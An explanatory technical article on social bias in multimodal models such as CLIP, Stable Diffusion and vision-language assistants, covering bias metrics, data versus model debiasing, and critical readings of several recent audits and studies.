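# Data debiasing and model debiasing: where to correct bias in multimodal AI models

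## What data debiasing and model debiasing change

A multimodal AI model handles more than one kind of data, usually images and text. Chat assistants that answer questions about photographs use such models, and so do image generators. The models learn from very large collections of pictures and captions, and they pick up stereotypes along with useful patterns. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, associated ties, cars and tools with men. When they prompted Google's image generator Imagen for a manager talking to a secretary, it showed the managers as men and the secretaries as women.

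Debiasing is the attempt to reduce such skews. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, use "debiased" for the result of any bias-reduction technique, however well the technique worked. The two main places to intervene are the data and the model. Data debiasing changes what a model learns from by removing examples, giving some more weight, or adding new ones. Model debiasing leaves the original training data alone and changes the training objective, the model's weights, or its internal representations, which are the vectors it computes between input and output. Which of these a practitioner can do depends on how the model was made.

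### How a multimodal model is made

The process starts with collection. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI gathered CLIP's training data, 400 million image-text pairs from the public internet. OpenAI compiled 500,000 search queries, beginning with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and looked for pairs whose text contained one of the queries. It took at most 20,000 pairs per query so that common subjects would not dominate. This cap balances subjects but not the people shown in the pictures, so if most pictures with "engineer" in the caption show men, most of the 20,000 will too.

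Filtering comes next. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) started from public datasets and removed sexual or otherwise unsafe material, low-resolution images, images with low aesthetic scores, and image-caption pairs that CLIP scored as poorly matched. That left 137 million pairs. It also used another model to write new captions for the web images, because the original ones are often noisy. Each of these steps can change who appears in the data and how the captions describe them, even though none is aimed at social groups.

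Pretraining is the long first round of training on this material. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller dataset. Developers often refer to the later rounds collectively as post-training. During deployment, the weights normally stay fixed while users submit their own prompts and pictures.

A CLIP-style model consists of two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector of several hundred numbers, and since the two vectors have the same length, one can compare a picture with a sentence directly. The yardstick is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Radford and colleagues trained on batches of 32,768 pairs. Within each batch, the objective pushes up the similarity between every image and its own caption and pushes down the similarity of the wrong combinations, of which there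 are more than a billion. Afterwards the model can sort pictures into categories for which it never had labelled examples. Someone writes a caption for each category, the model computes a similarity score lₖ between the picture and each caption, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(lₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ / T)

The temperature T, which CLIP learns during training, sets how sharply the probabilities change with the scores. At 0.01, the lowest value CLIP allows, a slight skew in the vectors can produce a large skew in the labels. For example, if a photograph scores 0.25 with "a photo of an engineer" and 0.22 with "a photo of a nurse", the probabilities are about 95 and 5 percent.

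*Mage-Flow* (2026), a report from Microsoft, describes a current design for a text-to-image model. One network encodes the prompt, and a second compresses images into latents, much smaller arrays of numbers from which it can restore the picture. The generator is a transformer with about 4 billion parameters that works on these latents. Training mixes the latents of real images with random noise, and the transformer learns which direction leads from the noise to an image that fits the text. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and moves toward such an image in steps, as few as four in the fastest version. A prompt such as "an engineer at work" leaves the person's gender open, so the result depends on the starting noise and whatever the model has learned about engineers. One picture is therefore poor evidence of bias, and it is much better to examine a hundred from the same prompt.

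A vision-language assistant joins an image encoder to a language model. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, the encoder is SigLIP-2, a close relative of CLIP. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), a small connecting network compresses each two-by-two block of image features into one token, the unit in which language models process text. The language model receives these image tokens in the same sequence as the words of the question and writes its answer one token at a time. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that developers leave image tokens out of the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) because the model does not have to produce images. Qwen's developers first trained the connecting network alone on 67 billion tokens, then the whole system on roughly two trillion more. An assistant can pick up bias from the image side or the language side, since the language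 model brings associations from its own text training and may answer from the wording of a question alone.

Developers often use one type of model to build another. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) notes that the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, the predecessor of Qwen3-VL, began with CLIP-style pretraining. Mage-Flow uses Qwen3-VL to encode its prompts. The Nemotron developers used Qwen3-VL to write captions and CLIP scores to discard pairs. A skew in one popular model could therefore reach others in several ways, and a team that wants to correct its image generator by changing the data may find that another company used some of the relevant data to train one of the generator's components.

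### Representation bias and association bias

A practitioner has to measure bias before correcting it. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give two definitions of bias, each with a version for data and a version for models.

Representation bias concerns how often a group appears. Let sₖ be 1 if an image shows a member of group k and 0 if it does not, and let πₖ be the target share that the practitioner has chosen for that group. Then

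representation bias = maxₖ | πₖ − E[sₖ] |

where E[sₖ] is the average of sₖ over the dataset, in other words the group's actual share. The formula takes the largest gap among all the groups. Groups may overlap, so genders, age bands and skin tones can all go on one list. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues infer the values of sₖ from the image and its caption, which means that they record perceived gender and not anyone's own account of it.

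Association bias concerns which labels go with which group. Let yᵣ be 1 if label r, say an occupation, applies to the image. Then

association bias = maxₖ,ᵣ | E[yᵣ | sₖ = 1] − E[yᵣ | sₖ = 0] |

The first term is the share of group k's images that have the label, and the second is the share among all other images.

If a dataset has 500 images of men and 500 of women, and the target is one half for each, representation bias is |0.5 − 0.5| = 0. If 80 of the men and 20 of the women are labeled as engineers, the label applies to 80/500 = 0.16 of the men and 20/500 = 0.04 of the women, so association bias is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. An auditor who only counted men and women would miss this association bias.

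Correcting one bias can also increase the other. If the practitioner deletes 60 images of male engineers, 20 engineers of each gender remain and association bias falls to about 0.005. But men then make up 440 of the 940 images, so representation bias rises from 0 to about 0.03. To bring both biases to zero by deletion, the practitioner would also have to delete 60 images of women who are not engineers, leaving 880 images and 40 of the original 100 engineers.

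For a model, the definitions use output probabilities instead of counts. Representation bias becomes the gap between πₖ and the average probability that the model assigns to group k. If the targets are equal, the model should give "man" and "woman" the same probability on a picture of a teapot. Association bias becomes the difference between a label's average probability on images of one group and its average probability on all other images. Suppose a model trained on the 1,000 images gave "engineer" an average probability of 0.20 for men and 0.05 for women. Its association bias would be 0.15, compared with 0.12 in its training data. Researchers have often observed this kind of amplification.

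Balanced data do not guarantee a balanced model. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out that CLIP may still link pilots with men after the pilot images have been balanced by gender, because cockpits look like machines and machines may go with men elsewhere in the data. The cockpit is then a proxy, a separate feature that correlates with the protected attribute (here gender).

The formulas don't set the target share, π. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues leave it open because, they say, the right value depends on context. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2024) defines an image generator as fair if it produces men and women with equal probability. Someone else might want pictures of engineers to match the actual workforce, or the population of the country where the product is sold. Gallegos and colleagues list both kinds of criteria, equal association across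 groups and agreement with a reference dataset, and hold that there is no universal specification. The target is a value choice, and it affects the measured bias. In the example above, a team that wanted 60 percent women would report a representation bias of 0.1, while a team aiming for parity would report none.

Association bias involves a similar but less visible choice. Its implicit target is zero difference for every label on a list, so someone has to decide which labels to include. "Engineer" plausibly belongs on the list, but "mother" does not, because a model that could no longer tell mothers from fathers would be worse.

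### What the practitioner edits

The simplest way to tell data debiasing from model debiasing is to ask what the practitioner edits.

In the engineer example, the practitioner could add images instead of deleting them. Adding 60 pictures of female engineers and 60 of men in other jobs would give 560 images of each gender, including 80 engineers each. The practitioner could also keep the original 1,000 images and weight them. If each male engineer counts as 0.625 of an example and each female engineer as 2.5, both genders contribute 50 engineers, and weights of about 1.07 for the other men and 0.94 for the other women keep the totals for men and women equal. This can mean drawing a picture of a female engineer four times as often as one of a male engineer. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used the two definitions to build a rebalancing algorithm that finds such weights for web-scale datasets.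 These changes to the data leave the model's architecture and training objective as they were.

Model debiasing changes the model and leaves the training examples as they are. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) cites FairCLIP, which corrects pretrained vision-language models by minimising the Sinkhorn distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Other methods change the model's weights directly or edit its internal vectors to remove a direction that corresponds to gender.

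Editing the data alone may not be enough to correct a model's bias. In *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks*, Savani, White and Govindarajulu (2020) trained networks for accuracy from different random starting weights and found that bias varied far more from run to run than accuracy did. So part of the bias in a finished model comes from the training run. Their networks classified tabular records and celebrity faces and were much smaller than today's multimodal models, so the size of the effect may well differ in multimodal models. A more ordinary argument for working on the model is cost. Adewumi and colleagues note that patching an existing model is usually cheaper than retraining it on corrected data.

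Fine-tuning causes the most confusion because it always changes the model's weights, but so does all other training. A team that fine-tunes a finished model on a balanced dataset, with the same objective as before, is doing data debiasing late. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained CLIP models on a billion image-text pairs and, in some runs, switched from the original data to balanced data after 10 or 90 percent of the training, with the objective unchanged. The switch at 90 percent amounts to fine-tuning on balanced data, and it would be odd to classify it differently from using the same data from the start. Fine-tuning is model debiasing when a team uses ordinary data but adds a penalty for differences between groups. Some teams do both at once, and they will not know which one helped unless they also test each separately.

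Example weights are a smaller grey area. Drawing an example twice as often has, on average, the same effect on the training signal as doubling its contribution to the loss, so it makes sense to count weights as an edit to the data if they follow from an example's group and label. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a method in which a second network adjusts the weights during training, according to where the first network makes large errors. That method belongs with model debiasing because it changes the training procedure.

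### Pre-, in- and post-processing

Much of the literature uses an older vocabulary from work on classifiers for tabular data such as loan applications. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training itself, and post-processing acts on a trained model. Hort and colleagues surveyed 341 publications and found that 123 use pre-processing, 212 use in-processing and 56 use post-processing; some use more than one.

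Data debiasing corresponds fairly well to pre-processing, and a new loss to in-processing. The terms are harder to apply when a trained model already exists, as is usually the case with multimodal models. Savani and colleagues proposed a fourth term, intra-processing, for methods that take a trained model and a dataset, typically a different one from the original, and return new weights. Their simplest method multiplies every weight by a random number close to 1, repeats this many times, and keeps the most accurate version whose bias stays under a set limit. Another of their methods is a form of fine-tuning.

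Later authors did not keep to that meaning, so a paper's label is a weak guide to its method. Hort and colleagues classify the work of Savani and colleagues as post-processing. *FairLangProc* (2025), which presents a software package for language models, reserves "intra-processor" for methods that involve no further training, and Gallegos and colleagues define intra-processing the same way, so the fine-tuning method would no longer qualify. Adewumi and colleagues instead use "preprocessing" for the training data, "intrinsic" for a trained model's representations, and "extrinsic" for its outputs.

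| Correction | What the practitioner edits | Kind of debiasing | Older terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove, reweight or add examples before pretraining | Training data | Data | Pre-processing |
| Fine-tune on balanced data with the old objective | Data for the later training | Data | Pre-processing by content; intra-processing (Savani and colleagues) by timing |
| Train or fine-tune with a fairness term in the loss | Training objective | Model | In-processing; intra-processing (Savani and colleagues) if the model already exists |
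| Adjust the weights of a trained model directly | Weights | Model | Intra-processing (Savani and colleagues); post-processing (Hort and colleagues) |
| Remove a direction from the internal vectors | Internal representations | Model | Pre-processing (Gallegos and colleagues); intrinsic (Adewumi and colleagues) |
| Reword prompts or change outputs | Neither data nor model | Neither | Pre-processing for prompts (Gallegos and colleagues); post-processing for outputs |

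The last row covers people who can use a model only through a company's website or programming interface. They can add "of various genders" to a prompt, or generate twenty pictures and choose a balanced set. Neither changes the model's associations, which will still affect the pictures the next user gets from a plain prompt.

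## Measuring the bias and finding its source

Representation bias and association bias are defined in general terms, so researchers measure them with scores suited to the model's task, such as ranking images, answering questions or generating pictures. Two scores can give different results about which model is fairer, so it helps to know how each one works before using it to look for the source of the bias.

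### The main measures

Suppose someone types "a photo of a doctor" into an image search engine built on CLIP. The query doesn't mention gender, so the gender mix of the results depends on the model and on the collection it searches. Max Skew measures how far that mix departs from a target:

Max Skew@k = maxₐ ln( fₐ / πₐ )

where fₐ is group a's share of the top k results and πₐ is its target share, usually its share of the whole collection. If 700 of the top 1,000 images show men and the target is one half, the score is ln(0.7 / 0.5), or about 0.34. A score of 0 means that the shares match the target. With two groups and equal targets the maximum is ln 2, about 0.69, which is the score for a page of nothing but men. Researchers usually average over many neutral queries. The groups can also be combinations of race and gender, as in *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with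 Counterfactual Examples* (2023).

Papers compute Max Skew differently, so a score of 0.2 in one paper isn't necessarily better than 0.3 in another. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) takes the absolute value of the logarithm. The 1,000 results above would then score 0.51, because women's share is 0.3 and ln(0.3 / 0.5) is −0.51. The number of results, k, ranges from 12 in *Probing Intersectional Biases* to 1,000 in *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025). *DeAR* (2023) initially computed skew with inconsistent settings for different models, and correcting this changed its baseline.

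Max Skew also does not measure whether the results match the query. A model that returned random pictures from a balanced collection would score close to 0. Researchers therefore need to pair Max Skew with a measure such as recall, the share of queries for which the right image appears among the top results.

Where a task has right answers, one can compare accuracy between groups:

accuracy gap = | accuracy on men − accuracy on women |

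Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025), in *Freeze and Reveal*, use this gap for photographs of people at work, in which the model has to identify a person's gender. If the model is right for 90 percent of the women and 60 percent of the men, the gap is 0.3. The trouble is that the gap also closes if the model gets worse for women. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, instead report worst-group accuracy:

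worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct answers in g / images in g)

This number can't rise unless the worst-served group does better. But neither formula distinguishes between kinds of mistakes. A model that misclassifies a tenth of female doctors as nurses and a tenth of male doctors as engineers has an accuracy gap of zero.

The remaining common measure for CLIP-style models works on the vectors directly. For a word c such as "librarian", Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, compute

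d(c) = [ mean cos(x, c) over images of women − mean cos(x, c) over images of men ] / standard deviation of cos(x, c) over all the images

A positive value means the model associates the word more with women than with men. Dividing by the standard deviation makes words comparable, but it hides the size of the raw difference. If all pictures of people are almost equally similar to "librarian", a tiny difference between women and men gives a large d. Whether that difference changes a label depends on the competing captions and the softmax temperature.

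Assistants answer in text, so researchers measure their bias by counting answers. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) ask questions such as "Is this person selfish?" about photographs of men and women, and subtract the share of "yes" answers for women from the share for men. An assistant that always answers "unsure" scores zero, the best possible result. For image generators, the usual measure is the share of women among the pictures generated from a neutral prompt. With 100 pictures and a true share of one half, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so an observed share of 57 percent would be weak evidence of bias.

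### Is it the person or the background?

All of these scores compare pictures of men with pictures of women, but the two sets also differ in their objects and backgrounds. Hirota and colleagues checked four popular benchmarks by training classifiers to predict gender from one feature at a time. Classifiers given only a list of the objects in the picture were right 71 to 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Classifiers given the picture with the person blacked out were right 58 to 66 percent of the time. Lighting was a weak predictor of gender in three of the four benchmarks.

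The researchers then altered these features and measured the bias again. Blacking out 10 percent of the objects changed the measured bias of the assistant LLaVA-OneVision by 20 percent on average, and that of one CLIP model by 17 percent. In the most extreme cases, small alterations changed scores by 43 percent for CLIP models and 175 percent for assistants. Those maxima may overstate the effect because they are relative, so a gap that grows from 0.02 to 0.05 counts as a 150 percent change. The researchers left out cases where the original gap was nearly zero, but small gaps can still produce large percentages. The averages are better evidence, and they are large enough to obscure many of the improvements that debiasing papers report.

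Correlations between gender and background in test images can mislead someone comparing bias corrections. *Balancing the Picture* (2023) measured Max Skew for CLIP and for CLIP-clip, a version without the vector dimensions most correlated with gender. On ordinary photographs from the COCO dataset, CLIP scored 0.27 and CLIP-clip 0.23. On synthetic pictures whose backgrounds no longer correlated with gender, the scores were 0.23 and 0.22, so the apparent benefit of the correction fell from 0.04 to 0.01.

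Bias that comes from backgrounds can still do harm. Real photographs have backgrounds, and a search engine may hide female pilots because of how they are photographed. But the source of the bias matters when choosing a remedy. If the model reacts to cockpits, removing gender information from its vectors may do little. Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a benchmark free of such proxies, and recommend reporting each bias score alongside its sensitivity to these alterations.

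The choice of test pictures can greatly change how models rank on bias. Ramos and colleagues compared 29 CLIP models by how unevenly they matched pictures of different groups to the right captions, then repeated the comparison on five clusters of similar pictures, such as sports scenes or people with guitars. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on the guitar pictures. The ranking resembled the overall one only on watermarked photographs (a rank correlation of 0.59 for gender). In the other four clusters, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.29, and none was statistically significant. Some clusters may have had little more than 100 images, so some of these differences are probably noise. Still, a team building a search engine for sports photographs should measure bias on pictures of that kind.

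### Errors in the labels

Every score also depends on labels for the perceived gender or race of the people in the pictures, and some of those labels are wrong.

Random errors in gender labels make a model look fairer than it is. In the search with 700 men among 1,000 results, a classifier that mislabels 10 percent of each gender would count 630 of the men correctly and 30 of the women as men, for 660 in all, and Max Skew would fall from 0.34 to 0.28. The other measures shrink in a similar way. If the test set is half men and half women, the same error rate turns a true accuracy gap of 0.20 in a task such as recognising occupations into 0.16, because each labelled group contains some members of the other. It also cuts the average difference in CLIP similarity by a fifth.

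Mistakes that depend on context can make balanced results look biased. Suppose a search for firefighters returns 500 women and 500 men, but the classifier labels 100 of the women as men because of their helmets and uniforms. Max Skew is then 0.18 when it should be 0. Girrbach and colleagues found similar mistakes in their own classifier, which sometimes assigned a gender from clothing when most of the person was out of sight.

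Human labels have errors too. Several models disagreed with the gender labels in FACET, a standard benchmark, on 10 to 13 percent of the images. After looking at examples, Girrbach and colleagues estimated that about 10 percent of these labels are wrong. If that is right, a perfect gender classifier would score about 90 percent on the benchmark.

With assistants, the errors can arise when researchers convert text into labels. *ViD* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) searches each answer for words such as "she" or "man" and excludes answers that contain none. The average therefore omits gender-neutral answers such as "the guard", which many people would consider the best. The rule also checks for female words first, so it counts "a man standing beside a woman" as female.

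### Tracing bias to the training data

Researchers long blamed training data for model bias but could not measure the link, because web-scale datasets have no demographic labels. In October 2025, Girrbach and colleagues produced such labels for LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs used to train open versions of CLIP.

To label people by gender, the researchers first used a detection program to draw boxes around them. They discarded boxes less than 30 pixels on a side, since automatic gender labels become unreliable below that size. This left about 200 million boxes in 108 million images. Three vision-language assistants then labelled 3 million of the boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers selected 100,000 of these, nearly all of which the three assistants had labelled identically, and used them to fine-tune a SigLIP model that labelled the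 rest.

The labeling of race and ethnicity began with a search of the captions for country names and ethnic terms. A box stayed in the data only if all three assistants chose the category that the search term suggested. That left 33.5 percent of the boxes from the search for Black people but only 2.7 percent from the search for Latino people. The classifier therefore learned from people whose appearance fits the category closely and may do worse on everyone else.

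On held-out images, the gender classifier was right 97 percent of the time and the race classifier 87 percent. But those images came from the same selection of pictures on which three models agreed, and such pictures are easier than average. Two human annotators provided a better test by checking 648 images. They and the classifier never confused men with women, and disagreed only over which pictures were unclear or mixed. For race and ethnicity, Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.638 between the annotators and the classifier, and 0.654 between the two annotators. The classifier therefore agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, though the annotators' own disagreements raise doubts about the categories. The classifier also marked White people as "unclear" more often than others, so their share of the dataset is probably higher than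 the reported 28 percent.

Even at 28 percent, White people were about four times as common as Black people, the next largest group. Men made up 42 percent of the boxes and women 35 percent. The researchers then took the images whose captions contained any of 63 words related to crime and compared each group's share of those images with its share of the whole dataset. Men's share was 57 percent higher in the crime-related images. The share of people perceived as Black was 51 percent higher, and the share perceived as Middle Eastern was 206 percent higher, or about three times their share of the dataset. The shares of White and East Asian people were both 22 percent lower.

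These figures come from matching words, which is imprecise. A caption with "arrest" may describe the police officer, and "battery", which is also on the list, may refer to a phone. This is a weakness when judging how the web portrays people. It matters less for predicting what CLIP learns, because the training objective matches the whole image to the whole caption, regardless of the person's role in it.

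### What the 60 to 70 percent means

The audit found a link between the dataset's gender skews and those of the models. Girrbach and colleagues selected 2,261 words for social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", that each appear in at least 100 captions. For each word, they took the images that have it in their captions and show only women or only men, and computed the share that show women. They plotted the model's bias, d(c), against this share and fitted a straight line.

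The fit had an R² of 0.71 when CLIP's bias was measured with images from LAION itself, and 0.57 and 0.64 with two other sets of images. For Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, bias was measured as the share of women in the generated pictures, and the R² was 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. The claim that 60 to 70 percent of the gender bias in these models can be predicted from the data is based on these results.

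R² is the share of the variation between words that the line accounts for, or how well it predicts that "nurse" leans more female than "sailor". An R² of 0.6 to 0.7 doesn't mean that the data cause 60 to 70 percent of the bias or that balanced data would remove that much.

Suppose a generator doubles every skew, measured as the distance from 50 percent. If 60 percent of the training images show men, 70 percent of its images do, and if 70 percent of the training images show men, 90 percent of its images do. Plotted against the training percentages, the output percentages lie on a straight line, so R² is 1. Yet half of each output skew comes from amplification by the model. Balancing the data would still remove all of the bias, because doubling a skew of zero gives zero. When two causes multiply like this, there is no single correct way to divide the result between them.

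R² is also unaffected by a shift that applies equally to all words. If the generator added 10 points to the share of men for every prompt, the line would move but fit just as well. Stable Diffusion seems to have a shift like this, because it generates mostly men for many categories that mostly show women in LAION.

A correlation between LAION's statistics and a model's bias also doesn't show that LAION caused the bias. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses a text encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on a private collection, not on LAION. If both collections contain similar stereotypes, LAION's statistics will predict bias that comes from the encoder. The only way to determine how much the data contribute to the bias is to change them, retrain the model and measure the difference.

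A curved relationship explains very little of the remaining 30 to 40 percent of the variance. When Girrbach and colleagues replaced the straight line with a cubic curve, R² rose by only one to three points. They think indirect associations are a more promising explanation. If "welder" often appears near "workshop", and workshops mostly appear with men, the model may associate "welder" with men more strongly than the captions containing that word would suggest. The cockpit that makes CLIP associate pilots with men is a visual example. Amplification that varies from word to word would also lower the fit, as would the optimiser and the way training samples the data. Some of the remainder must be measurement error from wrong gender labels, words with several meanings, and shares estimated from 100 generated pictures, so even a perfect theory of how bias passes from data to models would not reach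 an R² of 1 with these measurements.

The fit is also weaker within some categories of words than it is overall. The correlation between data and model was positive but low among 59 crime words and among 42 personality traits. Nearly all the crime words skew male in both the data and the model, so there is little variation to explain, and both sets of words are small. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appear often enough with people who aren't White. So the 60 to 70 percent figure applies to gender, and mainly to social roles.

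### Comparing datasets and model sizes

Another approach is to compare many finished models and ask which features go with bias. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, did this for 131 CLIP models from 26 training datasets. Their tests extend the similarity measure to two groups and two sets of words or pictures, one pleasant and one unpleasant. For each item w that represents a group, they compute

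s(w) = mean cos(w, pleasant items) − mean cos(w, unpleasant items)

and the effect size is the difference between the two groups' average s, divided by the standard deviation of s across both. A regression then related the effect sizes to the dataset, its size, the model's architecture and the number of parameters.

Of the factors studied, only the dataset affected the bias. Most of the other datasets had effect sizes 0.3 to 0.4 higher than CC12M, a fairly small collection whose makers replaced people's names with a generic word. The highest was DFN, at 0.61, whose developers had used a neural network to select the image-text pairs that would produce the most capable models. Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering for performance tends to increase bias, probably because nobody considers how the filter treats different groups.

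That may be right, but the tests are an awkward basis for it. Eight of the 26 measure whether flowers seem more pleasant than insects, or musical instruments more pleasant than weapons, and don't involve people. Better models show these associations more strongly, with correlations of up to 0.82 between effect size and performance. The regression pools all the tests and doesn't control for performance, so DFN's figure may be high partly because it produces good models. The gender tests count women seeming more pleasant than men as the expected stereotype. They contain nothing about occupations, so a team can't use them to find out whether its model will link engineers with men.

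In July 2026, Sarridis and colleagues published a larger comparison, of 194 models, to see whether scale reduces bias. They used two tests. In CelebA, models classify celebrities' hair as blond or not, and the difficult group is usually blond men, who are rare in the dataset. In UrbanCars, models tell city cars from country cars in composite pictures. The background and a nearby object may both suggest the wrong answer, as when a pickup truck appears on a city street beside a traffic light.

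Larger models are better at ordinary image recognition, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between parameter count and ImageNet accuracy. The correlation with worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA and only 0.05 on UrbanCars. When everything except model size was held constant, moving to a larger model raised ImageNet accuracy in 25 of 26 cases. It lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA in 16 of 26, by 0.56 points on average. On UrbanCars the average change was −4.2 points, but the individual results split 12 to 13 and varied widely. In one series of SigLIP2 models, worst-group accuracy went from 82 to 34 to 50 percent as size increased. Scaling up the model doesn't seem to reliably help with this kind of bias, but the claim that it hurts is much less certain.

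The amount of training data correlated more consistently with worst-group accuracy (0.57 on CelebA and 0.41 on UrbanCars). Sarridis and colleagues also attribute gains of up to 25 points to careful data selection. That figure is the gap between the UrbanCars averages for DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset (78.7 percent), and an unfiltered dataset of similar size (54.1 percent). But DFN-2B, another filtered dataset of the same size, averaged only 62.8 percent, about the same as the loosely filtered LAION-2B. The averages also cover different model designs, so 25 points is a best case for selection.

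The DFN data look bad in one comparison and good in the other, where models from the largest version, DFN-5B, had the best average on CelebA. These results are compatible because a model that recognises things well will correctly identify a blond man's hair, but may also have learned more of the web's associations between groups and pleasant words. A team that only needs reliable classification for everyone could reasonably choose DFN-5B. For a search engine that handles queries like "a trustworthy person", the association tests are more relevant. Neither study reveals much about occupational stereotypes, since CelebA is the only one of the scaling study's two tests that involves people, and it tests only hair colour.

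### Tracing bias to a component

Someone who can't retrain a model from scratch may care more about which part of the model to correct than about which data caused the bias. Kavuri and colleagues proposed a simple test in August 2025. They freeze one encoder, keeping its weights fixed, and fine-tune the other on examples that contradict stereotypes, then swap the two. They argue that the more biased encoder is the one that reduces the gender gap more when trained.

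Their main results come from VisoGender, a set of photographs of people at work. Some show one person and others show two, which is harder because the model has to work out who is who. PaliGemma2 is an assistant, so its text component is a language model.

| Model and pictures | Part trained | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, two people | None | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
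| | Text | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| | Image | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| | Both | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| PaliGemma2, two people | None | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| | Text | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| | Image | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.18 |
| | Both | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| PaliGemma2, one person | None | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| | Text | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| | Image | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| | Both | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

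For CLIP on pictures of two people, training the text encoder reduced the reported gap from 0.30 to 0.17, and training the image encoder reduced it to 0.08. For PaliGemma2, training the text side had the larger effect. CLIP's starting gap of 0.30 doesn't match the reported accuracies of 0.41 and 0.65, which imply a gap of 0.24. The 0.65, for women, may be a misprint for 0.71, which would fit the paper's average accuracy of 0.56. Training the image encoder reduced CLIP's gap more in either case, but training the text encoder may have reduced it by 0.07 rather than 0.13.

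The last block of the table shows why a gap should be reported with accuracy. Training only PaliGemma2's image encoder reduced the gap from 0.33 to 0.03, nearly as much as training the text side did. But the model became equally bad for everyone, with average accuracy falling from 0.63 to 0.40, which is worse than flipping a coin.

Kavuri and colleagues describe their conclusion as consistent across correction methods, but their own figures support this less well. One alternative method fine-tunes the model on stereotypical examples and then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. On pictures of two people, it gave a gap of 0.08 when applied to CLIP's text encoder and 0.33 when applied to the image encoder, the reverse of the main result. However, the model with the corrected text encoder was right only 6 percent of the time, so the method had mostly broken the model. Another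 method, which trains on a selected third of the data, left the gap at 0.29 for the image encoder and raised it to 0.37 for the text encoder.

Suppose the main results hold up. Does it follow that the part that responds most is the most biased? A small calculation suggests not. Imagine that CLIP's vectors contain one direction for gender. Pictures of men have a component of +a along it and pictures of women have −a, while the caption "a doctor" has a component of +b. Leaving aside everything else in the vectors, the caption's similarity to men exceeds its similarity to women by

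ab − (−ab) = 2ab

Setting b to zero removes this bias completely, because "doctor" no longer leans male. Setting a to zero also removes it completely, because the image encoder no longer distinguishes men from women. But only b is a stereotype. The value of a reflects an ability to see gender, which a model needs if someone searches for "a woman on a bicycle". The test would therefore attribute bias in the text to the image encoder.

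The difference in size between the text side and the image encoder is another explanation. PaliGemma2's text side has 2.5 billion parameters and its image encoder has 0.5 billion, so training the text side changes more of the model. Kavuri and colleagues offer this as a reason why the text side responds more, but they do not conclude that it weakens their test.

A further doubt is that the training examples come from a dataset of celebrity faces and contradict stereotypes about fringes, smiles, beards, glasses and age, while VisoGender is about occupations. Fine-tuning on faces whose captions say "he" or "she" may just have taught the models to recognise gender better, which would explain why accuracy on single people rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when PaliGemma2's text side was trainable. Better gender recognition is useful, but it isn't evidence about where occupational stereotypes are stored.

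A fairer version of the test would train the same number of parameters on each side, use examples about occupations and repeat the runs with different random seeds. The current test is better at showing where a correction is likely to work than where the bias came from, which may be enough for a practitioner. Zhao and colleagues provide some outside support for suspecting the text side of assistants, since they attribute gender bias in models such as LLaVA to language priors. But they describe their causal model as a heuristic, so this is closer to a shared hypothesis than a confirmation.

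Image generators have a text encoder too, and in Stable Diffusion it has attracted suspicion for different reasons. *LightFair* (2025) examined prompts for 80 occupations. For each one, its developers generated pictures of men and of women in that job and averaged the vectors of each set. They then measured how much closer the neutral prompt, such as "a doctor", lay to one average than to the other:

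D = | distance(prompt, average for men) − distance(prompt, average for women) |

They also generated 500 pictures per occupation from the neutral prompts and measured their gender bias. Occupations with a larger D had more skewed pictures. "CEO" lay closer to the men and "nurse" closer to the women. So some of the skew is already visible in the text vector, before any picture is generated.

For six occupations, *LightFair* also compared the skew among the text vectors with the skew among the vectors of the finished pictures, and found that the pictures were more skewed. It concludes that the text encoder introduces the bias and that the noise-prediction network, the part that turns noise into a picture, amplifies it. The first claim is more convincing than the second. Distances between texts and distances between pictures may run on different scales in CLIP's vector space, so a larger number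 for pictures doesn't have to mean amplification. The network could also have learned its own association between doctors and men from the training images. Correcting only the text encoder did make the pictures less skewed, which supports the diagnosis, but this evidence is also a response to a correction and has the same limits as the freezing test.

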